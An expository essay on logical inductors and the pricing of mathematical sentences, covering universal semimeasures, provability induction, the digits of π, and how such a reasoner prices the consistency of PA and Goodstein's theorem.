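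This gap is why Mercier and colleagues distrust limit-computable probabilities. They grant that statisticians also use methods guaranteed to reach the truth only in the limit. But sensible statisticians trust such methods on finite data only if the rate of convergence is reasonable, and a limit-computable probability comes with no such rate. Logical inductors cannot avoid this problem, because the argument applies to every market that satisfies the criterion. Coherence in the limit therefore cannot by itself justify relying on a market's current price. Demski's prior was already coherent in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues see the main advantage of logical inductors in how they behave before the limit.

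### Predicting sequences of bits

Demski's prior borrows from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, in which a computer runs on random bits. At its centre is the universal semimeasure. A semimeasure M gives every finite string x of bits a number between 0 and 1, such that

M(x) ≥ M(x0) + M(x1),

where x0 and x1 are the two ways of extending x by one bit. For an ordinary probability the two sides are equal. A semimeasure may lose some probability at each step, because a computer running on random bits may print x and then nothing more.

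A semimeasure is enumerable if a program can approximate each of its values with guesses that never decrease and that converge to the value. One semimeasure dominates another if its values are never less than some fixed positive fraction of the other's. A universal semimeasure is an enumerable one that dominates all enumerable semimeasures. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) compares three ways of defining such a prior. The first defines the prior of a string x as the probability that a universal computer fed random bits prints an output beginning with x. The second defines the prior as a weighted sum of all enumerable semimeasures, and the third accepts any universal semimeasure.

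*Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) explains that restricting the choice to ordinary computable probabilities would not work, because none of them dominates all the others. Putnam's diagonal argument shows the same thing. The paper also explains that after n zeros, for most n, a universal semimeasure gives the next bit a 1/n probability of being 1, to within a factor of about log² n. Laplace's rule gives a similar answer, 1/(n + 2), but a universal semimeasure can also learn any pattern that a program can print.

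To compare a logical inductor with M, we add new sentence symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, ... to the language. The axioms imply nothing about these sentences, which stand for the bits of an unknown sequence. The limit price of "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃" is the probability that the sequence begins 011. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these probabilities dominate M.

The proof is by contradiction. If the limit prices do not dominate M, then for every k some string has a price far below M's value for it. For each k, we can construct a trader that computes rising lower bounds on M and buys strings whose price is less than 1/(2(k + 1)) of the bound. The trader spends at most £1. Its average payout, with strings weighted by M, is at least 2(k + 1) times what it spends, and eventually reaches £(k + 1). Some sequence of bits must pay at least this average, and every such sequence is consistent with the axioms,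 so in some plausible world the trader is at least £k ahead. We can combine these traders by giving weight 2^(−k) to the one that aims for 4^k pounds. The combination risks at most £1 and its possible gains have no upper bound, which contradicts the criterion.

Suppose a program prints an infinite sequence of bits. M gives every beginning of this sequence at least some fixed positive probability, so the logical inductor's limit prices do too. If the limit prices give every beginning a probability of at least 1/1000, then a reasoner who conditions them on the bits seen so far can give the correct next bit a probability below 1/2 at most nine times, since ten such errors would bring the probability of the bits seen so far below 1/1024. The probability this reasoner gives the correct next bit tends to 1.

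This is consistent with Gaifman and Snir's theorem that no computable prior can learn every computable sequence in this way, because the limit prices are limit-computable but not computable. They are also not the only limit-computable probabilities that dominate M. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* states that some limit-computable measure dominates every enumerable semimeasure, but that none dominates every limit-computable measure. The second result also applies to the limit prices of a logical inductor.

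Domination does not hold in the other direction. Let the n-th bit represent the truth value of the n-th sentence of arithmetic, and consider the sequences that describe completions of PA. A program can list a consistent set of conditions on the bits that picks out these sequences, so by the theorem about infinitely many axioms, the limit prices give them a positive total probability, but M gives them probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that otherwise we could use M's rising approximations to compute a completion of PA, which no program can do.

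The difference explains why we cannot get reasonable beliefs about arithmetic by conditioning a universal semimeasure M on one more axiom of PA each day. M's probability for the axioms so far tends to 0, and the conditional probabilities are ratios of these vanishing numbers, so they may behave badly. In a logical inductor, the probability of the axioms stays above a fixed positive number, so conditioning on them works.

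## What logical inductors believe before the limit and about unprovable generalisations

Coherence in the limit does not constrain the prices on any particular day, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors also have good properties before the limit. Their theorems concern infinite sequences of sentences and describe the price of the n-th sentence on day n, possibly long before a proof of it can be found.

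### Sequences of theorems

A sequence of sentences is efficiently computable (or quickly computable) if a program can write down Xₙ in time polynomial in n. The program need not prove Xₙ. For example, "The 10^n-th digit of π is a 7" is short even when n is 1,000, although known methods of finding that digit would take at least 10^1000 steps.

If every sentence in such a sequence is a theorem of PA, then Pₙ(Xₙ) tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction. It holds however long the proofs are. For example, if the shortest proof of Xₙ has 2^(2^n) characters, the standard deductive process does not publish X₁₀ until day 2^1024, but the price of Xₙ on day n still tends to £1.

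Suppose instead that this price fell below 95 pence on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share of Xₙ on such a day, wait until the published theorems establish Xₙ, and then buy again on the next such day. It would never risk more than 95 pence at a time and would earn at least 5 pence on every share. The waits between purchases might be enormous, but there would be infinitely many opportunities to buy, so its profits would grow without bound. Checking whether a share has been settled can take longer than an efficient trader is allowed in one day, so the trader spreads the check over many days and treats the share as unsettled until the check is complete.

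For example, suppose a program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input but takes longer and longer as the input grows, and PA cannot prove that it always prints one of these. For each particular n, PA does prove "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2", because a record of the run is a proof. These sentences form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so the reasoner comes to expect one of the three outputs on input n by day n, without running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to G. H. Hardy, who could not immediately prove the formulas Srinivasa Ramanujan sent him. After verifying enough of them, someone in Hardy's position has good reason to trust the next.

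A reasoner assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, … to a sequence of sentences X₁, X₂, X₃, … "in a timely manner" if, for every margin ε, there is a day N after which Pₙ(Xₙ) is always within ε of pₙ. Matching the n-th sentence to the n-th day is arbitrary. If X₁, X₂, X₃, … is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so is X₁, X₄, X₉, …, so the reasoner must also come to believe the n²-th sentence by day n. The reasoner does not forget either, since another theorem implies that, for large n, the price of Xₙ stays close to £1 on every day after day n.

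### Alternatives

Most questions that interest a bettor, such as which of the three numbers the program will print, are not about sequences of theorems. Suppose that k sequences of sentences are efficiently computable and that, for each n, PA proves that exactly one of their nth sentences is true. Then the sum of those k sentences' prices on day n tends to £1. If the prices of the three sentences about the program's output added up to £1.10 on infinitely many days, a trader could sell one share of each, wait until the theorems ensured that exactly one of them was true in each plausible world, and pay out £1. The trader would gain 10 pence each time without knowing what the program prints.

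The inductively coherent programs described earlier also have this property. Logical inductors satisfy a much more general version that covers every linear relation between truth values, as long as a program can write the relations down efficiently. If exactly three of seven sentences are true for each n, the sum of the seven prices tends to £3, even while nobody can tell which three are true. If PA proves that Xₙ implies Yₙ for every n, then from some day on the price of Yₙ on day n is never noticeably lower than that of Xₙ.

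However, like inductive coherence, this theorem allows very unequal prices for the ten possible values of a distant digit of π, such as 91 pence for a 7 and a penny for each of the others.

### The digits of π

Garrabrant and colleagues get closer to Savage's one in ten with a theorem about sequences that look random. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every efficient rule that picks infinitely many sentences from it, the proportion of true sentences among those picked tends to p. The rules can take account of the market's prices, and the full definition also lets them give sentences fractional weights. If an efficiently computable sequence X₁, X₂, … is pseudorandom with frequency p, and PA decides every sentence in it, then Pₙ(Xₙ) tends to p.

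Suppose the frequency is 1/10 but the price is below 9 pence on infinitely many days. Picking the sentences that cost less than 9 pence is a permitted rule, so about a tenth of the sentences it picks are true. A trader that buys them earns at least a penny per share on average. If it never holds more than one unsettled share, it can make unlimited profits with bounded losses. Provability induction is the special case in which the frequency is 1, since every rule applied to a list of theorems picks only true sentences.

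*Logical Induction* illustrates the result with the sentence "the Ack(n, n)-th digit of π is a 7", which should get a probability of about 10 per cent for large n if such digits are hard to predict. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any fixed number of repeated exponentials. The sentence is easy to write down, but no efficient trader can compute the digit, and the market's own much slower calculations are unlikely to reveal it. The abstract gives the same probability for "the nth digit of π is a 7", but taken literally that example fails, because a program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n. A trader can therefore have the digit by day n, and the price tends to 0 or £1, whichever is correct.

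Even then, the 10 per cent depends on the theorem's assumption that 7s make up a tenth of the digits of π picked out by each permitted rule. It is not enough for 7s to make up a tenth of all the digits.

Some sequences of sentences are unpredictable, but the proportion of true ones never settles. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one made up of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on sentences. All the sentences in a block are equivalent, and their truth depends on whether some remote digit of π is even. The tenth block has a billion sentences, which is 90 per cent of the total so far. By the end of it, either at least 90 per cent or at most 10 per cent of the total have been true, so someone who priced each sentence at 50 pence looks badly calibrated, even though that was a sensible price for each one. A stronger version of the theorem, which considers only rules that pick a limited number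 of sentences before earlier ones can be settled, shows that the prices tend to 50 pence.

The theorem limits the difference between the price and the frequency but not their ratio, which matters to a bettor offered long odds on a rare event. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, so the frequency of primes in a sequence of ever larger numbers typically tends to 0. When it does, any prices that tend to 0 satisfy the theorem, even if they are always a thousand times too high or too low.

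### Sentences about the market's own prices

PA can describe the program that computes the prices, so the reasoner also has beliefs about its own beliefs. Let Sₙ be the sentence "the price of Sₙ on day n is below 80 pence". As with the earlier sentence about a price of 50 pence, traders would profit by buying noticeably below 80 pence and selling noticeably above it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Sₙ on day n tends to 80 pence, and that it is so close to 80 that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it is on.

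"Logical Induction" also proves that, for efficiently computable sequences of sentences, the difference between a sentence's price today and today's expectation of its price on any later day tends to zero. A reasoner who satisfies the criterion therefore cannot keep expecting to be more confident in these sentences next month than now.

### One sentence on one day

Sentence A, "2^400 − 593 is prime", belongs to the sequence of sentences "2^n − 593 is prime", for n of 10 or more. A test known since 2002 always decides in polynomial time whether a number is prime, so we can replace each false sentence with its negation and still have an efficiently computable sequence, now made up entirely of theorems. By provability induction, as n grows, the price on day n of "2^n − 593 is prime" approaches 1 when the sentence is true and 0 when it is false.

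None of this constrains the price of A on day 400. The theorem allows any finite number of exceptions, and A may be one of them. A also belongs to infinitely many other efficiently computable sequences, but the theorem allows exceptions in each of those too. Even a price of 0 on that day would not violate the criterion. For the sequence that repeats A forever, provability induction implies only that the price of A tends to £1.

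A is a theorem, so its limit price is £1. By Pratt's result it has a proof of moderate length, perhaps around a million characters, so the standard deductive process publishes A around day one million rather than after the 10^60 steps of trial division. From then on A is true in every plausible world, and anyone who buys it for less than £1 is certain to profit. The theorems do not determine whether the price has already been close to £1 for a long time by then or will take many more days to get there.

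### Every bounded version of B

Sentence B is the claim that no proof in PA ends in 0 = 1. Its bounded versions state that no proof with at most a given number of symbols ends in 0 = 1. PA proves each bounded version, because there are finitely many proofs up to any given length and PA can check them all.

Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. The sentence "No proof of 0 = 1 has f(n) or fewer symbols" is easy to write down, because it can contain a description of f instead of the value f(n). By provability induction, the sentence's price on day n tends to £1. For example, if f(n) is Ack(n, n), the reasoner comes to expect by day n that no proof of up to Ack(n, n) symbols contains a contradiction.

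By itself this is no great achievement, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. A program that treated every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction would do as well. Unlike that program, though, a logical inductor can put a high price on a theory's inconsistency before it reaches the contradiction. For example, suppose the n-th theory consists of PA and the false axiom "on input n, the program prints 3", where the program is the earlier one that only ever prints 0, 1 or 2. Each of these theories is inconsistent, and the obvious way to find the contradiction is to run the program. Yet the price of "the n-th theory is inconsistent" on day n tends to £1 as n grows.

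B itself behaves differently. PA neither proves nor refutes it, so by non-dogmatism its limit price is strictly between 0 and £1. Call this price b. The limit prices of B and some related sentences are as follows:

| Sentence | Limit price in pounds |
|---|---|
| No proof of 0 = 1 has up to a million symbols | 1 |
| No proof of 0 = 1 has up to Ack(10, 10) symbols | 1 |
| B: there is no proof of 0 = 1 | b |
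| There is a proof of 0 = 1, but none with up to Ack(10, 10) symbols | 1 − b |

The limit violates the Gaifman condition. Every finite conjunction of instances of B has probability 1, so the condition would require P∞(B) = 1. The reasoner also fails Gaifman inductivity, since the deductive process eventually outputs every instance and the probability the reasoner assigns to B still tends to b.

If we treat the limit as a measure on the completions of PA, the missing probability, 1 − b, lies on the completions that contain not-B. Each of these holds in some nonstandard model, where a smallest element satisfies the formula for "code of a proof of 0 = 1". The probability that this element is at most 10 is 0, and so is the probability that it is at most 10^100 or Ack(10, 10). By countable additivity, the probability that it is any ordinary number is 0, so all of the missing probability belongs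 to completions in which the supposed proof is longer than every ordinary number.

The theorems do not determine how large b is. The bounds based on a sentence's complexity involve an unknown constant, and in the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues b may depend on the order in which the program lists the traders. A reasoner who satisfies the criterion could be nearly certain of B or nearly certain of its negation.

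### Sentence C

PA proves every instance of sentence C (Goodstein's theorem), that the Goodstein sequence starting from a given number m reaches 0. These instances form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so the reasoner comes to believe the m-th one by day m, without computing the Goodstein sequence to its end. PA also has proofs of them that are much shorter than a complete calculation, because it can prove induction along any particular initial part of the ordering ε0.

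The general statement again has a limit price strictly between 0 and £1, and this price is lower than that of B for the same reason as under Demski's prior:

0 < P∞(C) < P∞(B) < 1.

In some of the models where C fails, B fails too. In others PA is consistent, but the sequence from some nonstandard starting number never reaches 0. The sequences from ordinary starting numbers reach 0 in all these models.

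### Should the reasoner be certain of B?

B says only that all its instances are true, so a reasoner who gives each instance probability 1 but gives B only 0.7 seems to have misunderstood B. Suppose a share that pays £1 if B is false sells for 30 pence indefinitely. Someone who sells one share a day collects 30 pence a day and never has to pay out, because nobody will ever find a proof of 0 = 1. The criterion doesn't count this as exploitation, because there are always plausible worlds in which B is false, and in those worlds the seller loses 70 pence a day.

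In the reasoner's defence, the deductive process supplies no evidence against those worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm receives only a list of facts about numbered sentences, such as that sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true. The theorems of PA also hold in its nonstandard models, so the list would be the same if the sentences were about one of those models. Mathematicians who are certain of B rely on something not on the list, such as their understanding of which numbers the axioms describe, or Gentzen's proof. Nobody has checked every instance of B, and on any given day the reasoner has seen only finitely many.

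The doubt is also harmless in one respect, because a process that publishes only theorems of PA never settles a bet on B or not-B. On questions that a search could settle, such as whether a contradiction will turn up within f(n) symbols, the reasoner ends up confident and correct. A positive price for not-B is also useful because logicians study the consistent theory PA + not-B, and conditioning on not-B gives a logical inductor for that theory. This might no longer work if the price of not-B tended to 0.

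The Sawin–Demski theorem shows that a reasoner certain of every true Π1 sentence would have to give up full coherence in the limit, and that even with a weaker form of coherence it would assign far too low a probability to some true Π2 sentences. This justifies leaving some true Π1 sentences in doubt, but it doesn't justify doubting B in particular, because the reasoner could adopt B as an axiom. The complaint about B is therefore better directed at the choice of PA as the background theory than at the criterion.

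A coherent reasoner could be certain of every true Π1 sentence and still reasonably give C a probability below 1, because PA could not prove C even if we added all those sentences as axioms. As the starting number increases, the number of steps a Goodstein sequence takes to reach 0 grows faster than any computable function that PA can prove to have a value for every input. Adding true Π1 sentences to PA does not make it possible to prove that a function growing this fast has a value for every input.

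### Adding the consistency of PA as an axiom

Conditioning each day's prices on B gives a logical inductor over PA + B, and the price of B now tends to £1. But PA + B cannot prove its own consistency either. Let B₂ be the sentence that PA + B is consistent, B₃ the sentence that PA + B₂ is consistent, and so on. Each of these implies the one before, and C implies them all. If the limit prices over PA were those in the first column, they would change as follows:

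| Sentence | Over PA | With B added | With B₂ added |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| B₂ | 0.70 | 0.875 | 1 |
| B₃ | 0.65 | 0.813 | 0.929 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.714 |

Each new axiom raises the probabilities of the sentences below it, but the next consistency statement remains in doubt. We can even condition on the whole infinite list, because the result about conditioning covers any efficiently computable sequence that is consistent with PA. PA together with all the Bs still cannot prove its own consistency, and it cannot prove C either, since all the Bs are true Π1 sentences.

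We could instead add C itself, or replace PA with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove both B and C, so a logical inductor over ZFC prices both at £1 in the limit. The consistency of ZFC then takes the place of B, and mathematicians have less reason to be certain of it than of the consistency of PA. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, if ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor over PA already comes to price the bounded consistency statements for ZFC close to £1.

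The criterion does not determine what to add. We could condition on not-B just as easily. The result would be a logical inductor over PA + not-B. It would assign probability 1 in the limit to the existence of a proof of 0 = 1, but by day n it would assign high probability to there being no such proof with Ack(n, n) or fewer symbols. It would satisfy every theorem about logical inductors. Somebody who knows which numbers PA is meant to describe has to choose between B and not-B.

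### Are beliefs that a program only approaches any use?

Mercier and colleagues argue that a probability that a program can compute only in the limit is "for our purposes as useless as a function that cannot be arithmetically defined". Besides the missing rate of convergence, they object that after any finite amount of computation we do not even know whether the current guess is too high or too low.

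The objection applies to someone who wants to know P∞(X) and has only the guesses to work from. But if the guesses converged at a computable rate for every sentence, a program could compute P∞ to any accuracy, and no program can do that for an assignment that is coherent over PA. A reasoner with such a rate would therefore not be coherent over PA, even in the limit.

A logical inductor's prices are also useful before the limit. Each day's prices are exact fractions that a program computes in finite time, and the theorems about sequences concern these prices directly. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π every day wants the prices of the ten possible values to be about 10 pence each and add up to about £1. It doesn't matter to them that each of these prices will tend to £0 or £1. At the end of their paper, Mercier and colleagues call for a middle ground between logical omniscience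 and complete ignorance of how sentences are related. They do not discuss logical inductors, but a logical inductor's daily prices seem to be a good example.

Their complaint about rates still applies in another form. "In a timely manner" means "from some day N on", and Garrabrant and colleagues place no limit on N. No program can compute a suitable N for every efficiently computable sequence of theorems and every margin. Such a program would also work for sequences that repeat a single theorem, which the earlier argument about the speed of convergence rules out. A bettor on day n therefore cannot in general tell whether prices have become reliable. A statistician with a large sample at least has a bound that depends on assumptions about the data.

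Counting in days also leaves out how long each day's computation takes. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues note that their guarantee concerns the stage at which a program recognises a pattern, and that the computation at that stage may take exponential time or longer. The same is true of logical inductors. The price of Xₙ on day n may be accurate long before the deductive process publishes Xₙ, but a person with a computer might have proved Xₙ in less time than it took to compute the price.

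For slow enough calculations, however, the market can predict something about the output before the calculation finishes, even if we count every step spent computing prices. The algorithm always finishes each day's prices, so it reaches the end of day n in some computable time g(n). Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2 but runs for more than g(n) steps on input n. Then for all large enough n, the market assigns probability near 1 to the output being one of the three before anyone who simply runs the program can see it. But g grows extremely fast, so nobody would ever attempt such calculations.

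Levine suggests using logical induction in games between programs that can read each other's code. A program might refuse to cooperate until it has proved that its opponent will cooperate, but before it finds a proof, it could use the price of "the opponent cooperates" as its degree of confidence. If it meets an infinite sequence of opponents whose code another program can efficiently generate, the theorems about sequences apply. They give no guarantee for a single game against one opponent, so there the program is in the same position as Savage's bettor.

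Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources poorly and does not determine which questions are worth thinking about, so it doesn't address Savage's concern about the effort of working out the digit. They expect a trade-off between the time needed to compute each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge, but they leave open how good this trade-off can be made.
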